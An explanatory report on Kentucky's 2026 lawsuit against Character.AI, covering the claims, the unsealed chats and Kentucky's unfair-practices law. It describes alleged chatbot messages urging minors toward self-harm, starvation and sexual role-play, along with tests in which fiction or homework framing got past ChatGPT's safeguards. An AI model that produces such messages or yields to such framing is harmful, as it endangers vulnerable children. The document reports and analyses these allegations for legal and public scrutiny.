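# Kentucky's consumer protection claims against Character.AI

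## What is Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI?

*Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc.* is a consumer protection lawsuit over Character.AI, a web and mobile service where people talk with AI characters. Russell Coleman, Kentucky's attorney general, filed it on 8 January 2026 against Character Technologies, which owns and runs the service, and its two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas Adiwarsana. Coleman alleges that the defendants told the public the service was safe while its chatbots manipulated children and exposed them to sexual, self-harm and suicide content. Bloomberg Government, in *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026), called it the first chatbot-harm case brought by a state. A month before the suit, 42 attorneys general from both parties had written to more than a dozen technology companies, urging stronger safeguards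 against chatbots that flatter their users or feed delusions.

Most of the public information about the case comes from the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit and states the plaintiff's allegations. A complaint does not prove those allegations, and no court is known to have ruled on this one.

### The service and its founders

The creator of a character on Character.AI gives it a name, a description and some example dialogue. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, then generates the character's replies. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), when a user sends a message, the model predicts what the character would say next based on the character's "definition" and the chat so far. For example, if someone describes a gruff sea captain and adds a few lines of gruff talk, the captain can answer questions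 that nobody scripted. Since June 2024, users have also been able to talk to characters aloud.

Character Technologies made some of the characters and users made the rest. They include celebrities, historical figures and characters from children's programmes such as *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. The company's model writes the replies for all of them, including those made by users. The Commonwealth of Kentucky, the plaintiff, cites this in arguing that the company is not protected by Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others.

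The service opened on the web in September 2022 and as a phone app in May 2023. It is free to use, with a paid tier at $9.99 a month that gives characters a longer memory and lets subscribers skip the queue at busy times. Kentucky alleges that the service has more than 20 million monthly active users. That number comes from Demand Sage, a third-party statistics site, though news reports have since repeated it without that caveat. Kentucky also cites an August 2025 magazine report that the service had more than 100 million characters and more than 2 billion minutes of chat a month. If the user and chat figures are both right, the average active user spends about 100 minutes a month on the service, though a small group of very heavy users could be raising that average.

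It is less clear how many of those users live in Kentucky. The Kentucky Lantern, in *Kentucky AG's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth*, quoted Coleman as putting the number in the "tens of thousands", with thousands of them under 18. The public version of the complaint gave no such count, only the inference that some accounts must belong to Kentuckians because the company's user data covers the whole United States. The paragraph just before that inference was entirely redacted.

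Shazeer and De Freitas previously worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model built for open-ended conversation. De Freitas had also co-invented an earlier model, Meena. Kentucky Attorney General Coleman alleges that Google kept both models from the public because of safety concerns, and that the two men knew this when they built a similar product of their own. Shazeer became chief executive of Character Technologies, and De Freitas became president. Horwitz (2026) reports in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* that Google licensed the company's technology and rehired both men in 2024. A Google spokesman said that Google had no part in developing Character.AI's products, and Coleman did not name Google as a defendant.

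Kentucky's complaint is inconsistent about when Character.AI was founded. It emphasizes a controversy in June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient. According to the complaint, Google then decided against releasing the model, and the founders, knowing of the dangers, left and "immediately founded" their company. Elsewhere, the complaint dates the founding to 2021. Character.AI launched publicly three months after the controversy, so the Commonwealth can still argue that the founders released the product with the warnings in mind. It will have more trouble arguing that they started the company in spite of those warnings.

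### The parties and the kind of case

The case, No. 26-CI-00029, is before Judge Phillip Shepherd in the Franklin Circuit Court, a state trial court in Frankfort. Coleman's staff lawyers are handling it with Motley Rice, a private law firm with offices in Washington and South Carolina. Character Technologies is a Delaware corporation based in Menlo Park, California. It registered to do business in Kentucky in August 2023 and lost that authority in October 2024, when it failed to file an annual report. Shazeer and De Freitas both live in California. The Commonwealth is suing them personally on the theory that they wrote much of the model's code and directed the conduct at issue.

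Coleman's suit is a civil enforcement action, in which a government asks a court to make someone obey a statute. Nobody faces prison, but the state seeks orders changing how the defendant behaves and money penalties for past violations. The Kentucky Consumer Protection Act (KCPA) bans unfair, false, misleading or deceptive acts in trade. It lets the attorney general sue whenever he has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking that ban and that a suit would serve the public interest. Coleman also invokes *parens patriae*, the doctrine that lets a state sue to protect its people as a whole.

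Unlike Kentucky, a family that sues Character.AI seeks compensation for a particular loss, so it has to connect that loss to the product. Megan Garcia sued the company in a Florida federal court in 2024 after her son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself at 14. Other families sued later, and CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) on multiple suits by parents who claimed that their teenagers had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service.

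Coleman's case instead concerns what Character.AI told consumers, what it left out and how it treated the children who used the product. The Commonwealth cites the deaths of Setzer and 13-year-old Juliana Peralta, whose parents sued in Colorado, as evidence of what the service can do to a child, but it does not seek compensation for either family. It therefore does not have to prove why one child died. It must still show that the company's practices fall within the wording of Kentucky's statutes, and it can collect KCPA penalties only for willful violations. Horwitz reported that Character.AI and Google settled Garcia's suit in January 2026, which ended her case before trial and did not affect Kentucky's.

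### The five counts

A count is a separate legal claim within a complaint. The Commonwealth brings five against all three defendants:

1. Unfair, false, misleading or deceptive practices under the KCPA, chiefly for presenting the service as safe and suitable for children and for hiding its risks.
2. Unfair collection and exploitation of children's data, also under the KCPA.
3. Violation of the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act (KCDPA), a privacy law in force since 1 January 2026, for processing the data of children under 13 without parental consent.
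4. Violation of other privacy protections, in two state statutes and two sections of the Kentucky Constitution.
5. Unjust enrichment, a claim under judge-made law that the defendants should give up profits they could not fairly keep.

In the third count, filed a week after the KCDPA took effect, Coleman asks the court to declare that the defendants' conduct "if continued, will violate" the law and to forbid it from then on. He seeks no penalty under that count for anything already done. The Record's article, *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*, was less precise, reporting that the company and its founders stand accused of violating the KCDPA. The Commonwealth also seeks $2,000 for each willful violation of the KCPA. The Kentucky Lantern reported this as $2,000 per count, which would come to $10,000 across five counts, but the total could be far larger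 if a court treated each misleading statement or each affected child as a violation.

The Commonwealth also wants a permanent injunction, the surrender of profits, its legal costs and a jury trial.

### The company's response

The day the suit made the news, a Character Technologies spokesperson told the Kentucky Lantern that the company was "reviewing the allegations" and that the safety of its users, including younger ones, was its highest priority. The spokesperson said the company had gone "much further than the law requires" by removing open-ended chat for users under 18 in the United States. The spokesperson also said the company had been in regular contact with Coleman's office for months and was disappointed that he had sued instead of continuing discussions.

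The chat restriction is the only concrete measure in that statement. The company had announced it on 29 October 2025, about ten weeks before the suit, and Coleman's complaint alleges that children could get round it with a false birth date. The spokesperson did not rebut the complaint's allegations about particular conversations and data practices. The company also did not immediately respond when Horwitz asked in October 2026 for comment on the newly disclosed passages.

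### From investigation to unsealing

The lawsuit grew out of an investigation. Several states, including Illinois, began investigating Character.AI after a 2024 wrongful death suit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Coleman's office obtained internal documents from Character Technologies before it sued and based part of the complaint on them.

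Character Technologies had marked some of those documents confidential, and the Commonwealth had signed an agreement to redact such material from its court filings. Section 367.250 of the Kentucky Revised Statutes also bars Coleman, as attorney general, from disclosing information gained through his consumer protection powers "beyond the extent necessary for law enforcement purposes in the public interest".

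On 8 January the Commonwealth filed a redacted complaint on the public docket and asked the court to hold the full version under a conditional seal. The redactions covered quotations from chats, user complaints to the company's help centre, and passages about the company's users and their ages. Kentucky courts presume that court records are public, and a judge can seal them only if the interests in secrecy outweigh that presumption. The Commonwealth argued that they did, because witnesses and companies under investigation would be reluctant to hand over documents if the state could not keep them confidential.

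The Commonwealth's request for secrecy was half-hearted. In the same motion, it took no position on whether the passages should stay hidden as the case went on and reserved the right to challenge the redactions. It also planned to ask the defendants to accept fewer of them. The Commonwealth seems to have been keeping its side of an agreement while preparing to get out of it. The only public copy of its draft order is unsigned, so it is unclear whether Judge Shepherd granted the request.

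The blacked-out passages became public nine months later, on 7 October 2026, when Coleman filed the unredacted complaint and shared it with Reuters. It contains chats in which, the Commonwealth alleges, bots encouraged users to cut or starve themselves. Horwitz did not report why the restriction was lifted. The company may have consented, the judge may have ordered disclosure, or Coleman may have relied on the law enforcement exception in KRS 367.250.

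Five days after that filing, Character Technologies sought bankruptcy protection under Chapter 11, the US procedure for reorganising or selling a company under court supervision. The company announced this in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the sale is before a federal bankruptcy court in Delaware.

The defendants' actions in the Kentucky court itself are hard to establish. The summonses of 8 January gave each of them 20 days from delivery to file a written defence or risk losing by default. Defendants in such cases often respond with a motion to dismiss, which argues that the claims fail even if the alleged facts are true, or by removing the case from state to federal court. The Commonwealth anticipated removal in its complaint, disclaiming every federal claim and arguing that a defence based on Section 230 would not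 give a federal court jurisdiction.

Web and news searches for January to December 2026 found no motion to dismiss, answer to the complaint, removal to federal court, remand to state court, or ruling. This is weak evidence that none exists, since routine filings in a state trial court rarely make the news. Only the Franklin Circuit Court's docket could confirm it.

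## What does Kentucky say the chatbots did to children?

Kentucky alleges that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged children to hurt or kill themselves, promoted eating disorders, drew children into sexual conversations, made light of drugs and alcohol, and posed as mental health professionals. Its evidence comes from the company's own records, lawsuits by families, and tests by journalists and advocacy groups. This evidence is fairly strong that the chatbots could produce such messages, but much weaker on how often children received them and how the messages affected those children.

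### The alleged harms

The most serious allegations concern self-harm and suicide, but most of the examples are redacted in the January complaint. One passage begins "Multiple Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to" and the rest is blacked out. Horwitz, who saw the unredacted complaint, describes a chat in which a bot encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm to go further, presenting injury as a way to feel better.

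On disordered eating, the Commonwealth cites a chat in which a user felt bad about their appearance, and the bot insulted their looks and advised them to starve themselves. It also relies on a reporter's conversation with a bot that promoted anorexia.

The sexual allegations range from unwanted remarks to explicit role-play. Most of the detail comes from the families of Sewell Setzer III and Juliana Peralta. Two other families, who sued in Colorado and New York, also alleged that the app exposed their children to sexual chats. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Oregon Department of Justice, 2026) that some children had discussed suicide in the app and others had been "pulled into sexual conversations". He was opposing the sale of the company's data at the time and gave no examples.

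The allegations about drugs and alcohol have the least support. The Commonwealth cites a general finding by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, and one chat about cocaine. The January text contains no example involving alcohol.

Finally, the Commonwealth alleges that bots labelled "psychologist", "therapist" or "doctor" gave minors mental health advice. This allegation differs from the others because a false credential can mislead a child even if the advice is harmless. The Illinois Attorney General described the same kinds of characters in October 2026, when 40 attorneys general raised concerns in the company's bankruptcy. The Commonwealth also cites a Common Sense survey in which 12% of teenagers said they used AI companions for emotional or mental health support.

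### The unsealed chats and user complaints

The chats disclosed in October 2026 are the Commonwealth's most direct evidence. The Kentucky Attorney General told the court that the complaint quoted or reproduced several of Character Technologies' confidential documents. The blacked-out chats therefore probably came from the company's own files, so the company would struggle to dismiss them as fabricated.

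The examples that Horwitz describes date from 2025, which also helps the Commonwealth because the company had already announced safety measures. In October 2024 it announced a pop-up directing users to a suicide prevention line and changes to the models that minors used. In December 2024 it said it would limit minors to characters that its safety staff had reviewed. If minors had the 2025 conversations, these measures did not prevent them.

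Even a genuine transcript can mislead. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear and that the filing does not give everyone's age, although it alleges that at least some users were children. A user might have been testing the filters or steering a role-play towards a dark theme, and a curious adult and a distressed 13-year-old could leave similar logs. This uncertainty matters a lot for the claim that the service harmed children, but less for the claim that the company misdescribed its product, because its safety promises covered users of every age.

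A handful of transcripts also cannot show how common such chats were. On a service this heavily used, some appalling exchanges would get through even if the filters caught nearly everything. One sentence in the January complaint appears to count a particular kind of chat thread, but both the number and the kind are blacked out. Horwitz does not report the number. A large count from minors' accounts would help Kentucky's case more than any single quotation.

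The user complaints are evidence of what the company knew. In March 2025 a user emailed the company's help centre to say that a bot had turned aggressive, mocked them as a mentally ill child and urged them to kill themselves. The help centre sent an automated reply promising to look into it. In June 2025 someone the Commonwealth describes as "another minor" sent a complaint, but its contents remain redacted in the January version.

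An email like this shows that someone told the company about the conversation, though it doesn't prove that the conversation happened as the user described it. This matters to whether any violation was willful, because a company that keeps receiving such reports will struggle to claim it didn't know. Two emails are weak evidence of a pattern for a service with millions of users, but the company's files may contain many more.

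### The deaths of Sewell Setzer III and Juliana Peralta

Kentucky's account of both deaths comes mostly from the families' lawsuits, so much of it repeats other plaintiffs' allegations. Some of the underlying material is more solid. The complaint reproduces screenshots of the chats and cites Setzer's journal and a police report, both as described in his mother's lawsuit.

Setzer lived in Florida and began using Character.AI at 14. Within a month or two, his parents noticed that he was withdrawing to his bedroom. He had trouble at school and was newly diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder. He paid for the monthly subscription. His conversations with characters from *Game of Thrones* became highly sexual, and one bot encouraged him to engage only with it. The Commonwealth alleges that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot echoed them. He wrote in his journal that he felt he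 had fallen in love with a character called "Dany". According to the police report, he was messaging that character just before he died.

Peralta, who was 13, grew attached to "Hero", a bot based on a video game character. Its replies professed love for her. Her parents' suit alleges that other bots had sexual conversations with her and that one described violent abuse. She distanced herself from friends and family. In October 2023 she told Hero that she was going to write a suicide letter, and she died on 8 November 2023. Police found the app open on her phone, in the middle of a romantic conversation.

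LEX 18's *Kentucky becomes first state to sue AI chatbot company over child safety*, which relayed a release from Coleman's office, wrongly put Peralta's death in 2025, perhaps because her parents sued that year. The error matters because a death in 2025 might suggest that the company's safety changes had failed. Peralta died in November 2023, before the company made those changes.

In both cases the child's mental health got worse after they started using the service. The chatbots may have caused the decline, or a teenager who was already becoming ill may have turned to a chatbot for company. Both could be true of the same child, and which explanation is right can't be determined from the chat logs alone.

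The families' point about missed warnings does not depend on which explanation is right. Kentucky cites a report by CBS's *60 Minutes* that Peralta mentioned 55 times that she intended to kill herself, and that the app never alerted her parents or sought help. Kentucky does not explain in its complaint who counted those mentions or how. If the count is accurate, the company had dozens of chances to respond to a child in danger.

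No trial has tested these allegations. A survey of court dockets, *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), found that as of 25 October 2026 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The Setzer and Peralta suits both settled, so no jury will decide what the chatbots contributed in those cases.

### Tests by journalists and advocacy groups

Tests avoid one weakness of the unsealed chats, because the tester knows who was typing and what age the account declared. But they are biased, since testers usually look for harmful responses.

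The clearest example is a November 2024 article by Maggie Dupré for the technology site Futurism. A reporter used an account with a declared age of 16 to talk to a pro-anorexia bot, one of many that had tens of thousands of user interactions. The bot encouraged extreme food restriction and intense exercise. A warning appeared only after the harmful exchange and did not end the conversation. The test shows that a self-declared minor could reach such a bot and get dangerous advice, but not that the service steered children towards it. The test also took place before the December 2024 limits on minors' access to characters.

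Common Sense Media's April 2025 assessment of Character.AI concluded that the service lacked effective guardrails, particularly in voice mode, where teenagers could easily get explicit sexual role-play and dangerous advice. It also warned that bots sometimes claimed to be real people, contradicting the service's disclaimers. The Commonwealth quotes these conclusions without describing the accounts or prompts the testers used, so readers of the complaint cannot tell how persistent the testers had to be to get these responses.

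The Commonwealth reads more into Common Sense's second assessment, from November 2025, than its wording supports. It cites the assessment right after alleging that Character.AI's bots encourage teenagers to harm themselves, but the passages it quotes are about chatbots in general. In them, Common Sense warns that chatbots "miss critical warning signs", lose focus on what matters and may delay real help by sounding sympathetic. Those are serious failings in a product teenagers use for support, but failing to notice a crisis is different from encouraging self-harm.

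*60 Minutes* broadcast its report on 7 December 2025, after Character Technologies announced that it would remove open-ended chat for minors. Researchers logged in with a false age and clicked past a suicide-help message to keep chatting. They also found bots imitating celebrities, including one imitating the American football player Travis Kelce that discussed using cocaine with someone the complaint calls a "teen participant". It is unclear whether this person was a teenager or an adult posing as one.

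In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa describes another test chat, quoted in a court filing in the bankruptcy case. A researcher posing as a 12-year-old talked with a Character.AI bot playing a 21-year-old man. After the service filtered one message in a sexual exchange, the bot tried to move the supposed child to a private chat. Brinsa does not identify the researcher or date the conversation.

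In each of the Futurism, *60 Minutes* and bankruptcy-filing tests, the service detected a problem and displayed a warning or blocked a message, but the conversation could continue. This is probably the Commonwealth's best-supported factual claim about the safeguards, because different people encountered this flaw in different kinds of chat.

One test offers some evidence against Kentucky's account. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour in the unsealed chats and could not, but does not describe the attempts in any detail. By then the company had restricted minors' chats and added crisis tools, so his result is weak evidence about the service in 2025. It is more relevant to whether the behaviour continues, which a court would want to know before ordering the company to change its product.

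### Newer research on minors in crisis

The most detailed recent figures come from a test of ChatGPT, which is a general-purpose assistant rather than a companion service. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group, ran the test, which Brinsa summarises. In October 2026 its researchers set up four free accounts with a stated age of 13, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Canada. From each account, they asked ChatGPT the same 30 questions, ten each on eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm, starting a new conversation for each question.

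The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. They then pressed further on the other 71, for up to 20 more minutes each, often by presenting the question as homework, research or fiction. This produced 49 more harmful answers, bringing the total to 98 of 120 (82%). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the method was not applied consistently across AI products.

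The group had also linked each account to a parent's account. Only two of the four parents received any alert, and none were alerted to the questions about eating disorders. A month earlier, testers at Common Sense's Youth AI Safety Institute had received an eating-disorder alert from ChatGPT on a paid account. They reported that alerts came only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive history, and that users of new accounts could discuss suicide or self-harm for up to an hour without triggering one.

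These percentages do not measure how often an ordinary teenager gets a harmful answer, and they cannot be applied to Character.AI, which runs a different model. But persistence may have a similar effect there. ChatGPT's safeguards failed in most of the conversations where the researchers persisted, and companion services are built for long conversations. Role-play also begins with the fictional framing that the researchers had to add. A court would learn much more from a similar test of Character.AI, with fixed questions and accounts of known age, than from the scattered examples in the complaint.

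### What the families had to prove, and what Kentucky must

To link a child's death to a product or a company's carelessness, a parent usually has to prove that the death would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that it was foreseeable enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Suicide makes both harder to prove. The company can point to earlier illness or trouble at school, and can argue that the child's own act broke the chain of causation. The parents would need medical records, expert witnesses and as much of the chat history as they could get.

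The Commonwealth may not have to prove as much because it is attacking a business practice. The KCPA lets the attorney general seek an injunction against anyone who "is using, has used, or is about to use" an unlawful practice. "About to use" covers conduct that has not yet hurt anybody. On the deception claim, the chats matter mainly because they may show that the company's safety statements were untrue. A chat with an adult tester in another state could help show that, even though it harmed nobody.

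But Coleman's complaint also claims that the defendants' omissions and misrepresentations "caused substantial harm to minors and families within the Commonwealth", and that their unfair practices caused harm that Kentucky consumers could not reasonably avoid. If Judge Shepherd holds the Commonwealth to those allegations, the state will need evidence of injury in Kentucky, though not necessarily a death. For example, explicit sexual messages to a 12-year-old in Louisville could count as harm without any dispute over what caused a suicide.

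### Evidence about Kentucky children

Neither the January complaint nor the unsealed passages that Horwitz quotes identify a Kentucky child, which is the largest gap in the public evidence. It is unconfirmed whether the rest of the unredacted complaint identifies one. Both named deaths happened in other states. Coleman has said that children in Kentucky have "fallen prey" to the technology, but he gave no example in the announcement that LEX 18 reported.

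Many Kentucky children very likely used the service. The Oregon Department of Justice says there are more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Kentucky has a little over 1% of the US population, so its proportional share would be more than 20,000 minors' accounts. Some of those would be duplicates or abandoned, so the estimate could be consistent with Coleman's figure of "thousands" of active users under 18. Children who gave a false birth date would add to the total.

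Character.AI's records could help show whether children in Kentucky who used the service were harmed by it. According to the Oregon Department of Justice, the records include chats and users' IP addresses, which often reveal their approximate location. With access to these records, the Commonwealth could look for and count harmful chats on minors' accounts in Kentucky.

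## What does Kentucky law count as unfair or deceptive?

The chats, user complaints and tests matter legally only if they help show a practice that the Kentucky Consumer Protection Act (KCPA) bans. The KCPA bans unfair, false, misleading or deceptive acts "in the conduct of any trade or commerce" in KRS 367.170, the section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes headed *Unlawful acts* (2023). The section adds that "unfair shall be construed to mean unconscionable", which roughly means so one-sided or oppressive that a court will not tolerate it. The state's official index, the Kentucky General Assembly's *Kentucky Revised Statutes* (2026), still listed the section in August 2026, with no pending change.

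The definition applies only to the word "unfair", so a false claim about safety breaks the law even if it isn't unconscionable. The Commonwealth can therefore win its deception claim even if it loses on unfairness.

The legislature passed the ban in 1972 and amended it once, in 1976. A company called Dare to Be Great argued that the ban was too vague to enforce because the Act didn't define its terms. Kentucky's highest court disagreed in 1974, writing that "false, misleading and deceptive" had meanings "generally well understood by those who want to understand them". *Telcom Directories, Inc. v. Commonwealth ex rel. Cowan* (1991), a Kentucky Court of Appeals decision, later quoted that passage. The 1974 court's sentence didn't include "unfair", and the legislature probably added the definition of "unfair" in the 1976 amendment.

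### Is a free service "trade or commerce"?

The statutory text weighs against any argument by Character.AI that it isn't engaged in trade with people who use it for free, as most of its users do. KRS 367.110, the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Definitions* (2025), defines trade and commerce as the "advertising, offering for sale, or distribution of any services" or property, and includes any trade that directly or indirectly affects the people of Kentucky. Because "offering for sale" is only one of three alternatives, a company also meets the definition by distributing a service for free or advertising it.

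If a judge requires some kind of exchange, the Commonwealth has a second argument. The company sells subscriptions, and the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that users provide "a monetizable audience and sensitive personal data" that the company turned into revenue.

Kentucky courts have limited the phrase in some learned professions. According to *Kentucky*, a handbook chapter on the state's consumer law, the KCPA's coverage of a medical practice depends on whether the conduct involves its entrepreneurial, commercial or business side. The Act could therefore cover a clinic's advertising but not a doctor's diagnosis. An entertainment company would struggle to use that exception, even if one of its characters calls itself a psychologist. The definition easily covers a free app, though none of the Kentucky decisions discussed below involved one.

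### What makes a statement deceptive?

Kentucky's ban resembles section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces. In a 1983 policy statement, the FTC set out a test for deception with three steps:

1. There must be a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The agency does not have to find anyone who was actually fooled.
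2. The agency takes the view of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If a seller aims at a particular group, such as children, it considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message.
3. The point must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's choices about the product. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, along with claims or omissions that significantly involve health or safety.

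Suppose a company advertises a child's car seat as crash-tested when it never tested the seat. The claim is likely to mislead, a sensible parent could believe it, and the claim could easily determine which seat the parent buys.

The Commonwealth uses this test in paragraph 125 of its complaint, which alleges that the defendants' omissions and misrepresentations were "material" and "likely to mislead reasonable consumers". Kentucky's own courts have been less formal. The leading case is the Kentucky Supreme Court's *Craig & Bishop, Inc. v. Christy Piles, et al* (2008). Charles Warner, 19, went to a used car dealer with his girlfriend, Christy Piles, to see an advertised Mustang. The dealer told them the Mustang had been sold and sent them home in a $14,000 Camaro before arranging a loan. When the financing fell through, they tried to return the Camaro, but the dealer had sold Warner's trade-in.

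A jury found that the dealer had violated the KCPA, and the court upheld the verdict. Without working through a list of elements, the court held that the jury could reasonably find the dealer's practices false, misleading or deceptive "as these terms are commonly understood", whether or not the evidence also proved common-law fraud. It cited a 1998 decision about a dealer who described a van as "new" without disclosing its history before the sale, so failing to disclose something can also be deceptive.

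The dealer argued that predictions about the future can't violate the KCPA. The Kentucky Supreme Court called that argument "suspect", especially for predictions about a seller's own conduct, but did not rule on it. This leaves some room for claims based on a company's promises to keep its product safe.

Under the Telcom decision, the state does not have to prove that anyone was actually deceived. Telcom argued that it did, but the Kentucky Court of Appeals answered, "We find no such requirement in the statute." The court also agreed with the Franklin Circuit Court, where Coleman has now sued, that Telcom's documents were so plainly misleading that no trial was necessary. A later appeals opinion mistakenly credits the Kentucky Supreme Court with the rule on actual deception. The Supreme Court had sent the case back, and the Court of Appeals made the ruling. Judge Shepherd would ordinarily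 have to follow that ruling, but the Supreme Court could still disagree with it.

The closest precedent to Kentucky's case against Character.AI is probably *American National University of Kentucky, Inc. v. Commonwealth of Kentucky* (Kentucky Court of Appeals, 2019), because it was also an attorney general's suit over claims on a website. A career college had posted an "employment rate" for its graduates on a page called "Success Rates". The rate counted graduates with any job, even one unrelated to their studies. The college also calculated a "placement rate" for its accreditor, which took account of whether graduates worked in their field and was usually much lower. For three years the website did not explain the difference.

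After a ten-day trial without a jury, the judge found that the page violated the KCPA. Although the college had not invented its number, the page was misleading because readers would take the number to mean something else, and the college had left out the information that would have corrected them.

### What makes a practice unfair under federal law?

A practice can be unfair even if the seller tells no lies. Under a definition that Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it meets all three of these conditions:

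1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

A small loss can be substantial if it falls on many people. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness also counts risks to health and safety, but says that emotional impact alone is not ordinarily enough. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm would therefore meet the first condition, substantial injury, much more easily than one that only upset its users.

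The older approach dates from 1964, when the FTC was writing rules for cigarette advertising. The FTC considered whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it substantially injured consumers. The US Supreme Court mentioned these criteria with apparent approval in 1972, and courts in many states adopted them for their own consumer statutes.

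The FTC moved away from the moral language in 1980. In 1994, Congress barred the agency from using public policy as its primary basis for calling a practice unfair. These changes made federal law more predictable, because a judge now has to compare injuries with benefits instead of deciding what is immoral. State courts that kept the older criteria can still find a practice unfair mainly because it is oppressive.

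### Is "unconscionable" a stricter test?

The word "unconscionable" comes from contract law, where judges usually look at how the parties made the bargain, such as whether one side hid a term or the other had no real choice, and at whether the terms are grossly one-sided. Ordinary hard bargaining is not unconscionable.

Kentucky's definition may therefore be narrower than the federal one. If a video service's confusing cancellation page costs each of a million customers an extra $5, the FTC could call that unfair because the total loss is large, customers can't easily avoid it and the confusion benefits nobody. A Kentucky judge might agree with all of that and still not find a $5 loss unconscionable.

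The Commonwealth can respond that Kentucky courts read the Act broadly. The Kentucky Supreme Court held in 1988 that the Act should have "the broadest application", as the Court of Appeals noted in the career college case. The Act's statement of purpose, Kentucky Revised Statutes (KRS) 367.120, *Legislative intent* (2024), calls for "a strong and effective consumer protection program" and refers to the public's "well-being", which covers more than money. The 1974 court also said the Act's terms are at least as broad as the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

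But a generous reading has limits. In the same career college case, the trial judge counted a new violation for each day the misleading number stayed online, partly because the legislature had not anticipated the internet. The Kentucky Court of Appeals sympathised with this reasoning but reversed, because courts cannot add words to a statute to suit new technology. Character Technologies could use the same argument against any reading of "unfair" that gives the word "unconscionable" no effect.

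Kentucky judges are also not required to follow the FTC. The Kentucky General Assembly bill *An Act relating to consumer protection* (2015) would have directed courts to be guided by the agency's policies and by federal decisions on section 5, but that clause does not appear in the 2023 text of KRS 367.170. Its absence is weak evidence of what the legislature wanted, since bills fail for many reasons. The bill would also have kept the definition of "unfair" as "unconscionable", so its drafters evidently thought a court could apply that definition and still use federal law as a guide.

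None of the Kentucky decisions discussed here defines "unconscionable" as the KCPA uses it. Judge Shepherd could borrow from contract law, use the federal test and require something worse than ordinary injury, or use the older criteria, where "oppressive" comes closest to the statutory word. The stricter definition may hurt the Commonwealth less than it would in a billing case, because Coleman's allegations are about children, and taking advantage of someone who can't protect themselves is close to the core of unconscionability. Coleman would still need to prove both that the company exploited the children's immaturity and that some of them were harmed.

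### Which tests does the complaint use?

The Kentucky Attorney General does not choose between the tests. The main paragraphs combine them:

| Paragraph | Count | What the Commonwealth alleges | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | One | The practices are unconscionable, offend public policy, and are "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous" | Kentucky's definition and the older criteria |
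| 125 | One | The omissions and misrepresentations were material, likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and caused substantial harm | Federal deception test, with an added claim of injury |
| 127 | One | Consumers could not reasonably avoid the harm, and the practices violate public policy | Part of the federal unfairness test and the older criteria |
| 133 | Two | The use of children's data is immoral and oppressive, offends public policy, and causes substantial injury that benefits do not outweigh | The older criteria and part of the federal unfairness test |
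| 134 | Two | Targeting minors, exploiting their vulnerabilities and monetising their data are unconscionable | Kentucky's definition |

Pleading several tests at once is sensible when nobody knows which one the judge will use. But in the paragraphs setting out count one, the main claim about safety, the Commonwealth does not allege that the harm outweighs the service's benefits. If Judge Shepherd applied the full federal test, the company could object that an element is missing. This is less of a problem for count two, which incorporates all the earlier paragraphs, including the allegation in paragraph 127 that consumers could not avoid the harm. A judge would probably let the Commonwealth amend its complaint to fix the omission, but it would still eventually have to prove that the harm outweighs the benefits.

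In count one, Kentucky also does little to explain why the practices are "unconscionable," the word its statute uses. In paragraph 118, the state simply asserts that they are. Paragraph 134 is better because it connects the word to particular conduct.

### Does the state have to prove intent or gross negligence?

Some Kentucky decisions seem to require bad intent or gross negligence, but they concern broken contracts. According to the legal research site Midpage, the Kentucky Supreme Court distinguished incompetence in carrying out a contract from intentional or grossly negligent conduct in *Capitol Cadillac Olds, Inc. v. Roberts* (1991), a dispute over a new car. *Keaton v. G.C. Williams Funeral Home* (2013) applied that distinction to a funeral home accused of burying a woman in the wrong plot. The family lost because carrying out a contract incompetently does not, alone, violate the KCPA.

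In 2019, the career college cited *Keaton* to argue that the attorney general had to prove at least gross negligence. The Kentucky Court of Appeals rejected this argument, holding that *Keaton* addressed when failing to provide a contracted service violates the KCPA and did not set a rule for misleading advertising. Character Technologies will therefore have difficulty using these cases against the deception claim. It has a better chance of using them against any allegation that amounts to saying the safety filters worked badly, since that looks more like incompetent performance.

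State of mind does matter for civil penalties, which require a "willful" violation. The KCPA doesn't define the word. The college wanted it to mean an intent to deceive or injure, but the Kentucky Court of Appeals adopted a dictionary definition under which "inexcusable carelessness" is enough. A company can therefore owe penalties without meaning to mislead anyone, if it was careless enough about whether its claims were true.

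A practice can break the law without being willful. In February 2011 the college added an explanation of its employment rate to the website. The trial judge found that the revised page still broke the law, but no longer willfully. If a court made similar findings here, Coleman could obtain an order stopping a practice without collecting a penalty for it.

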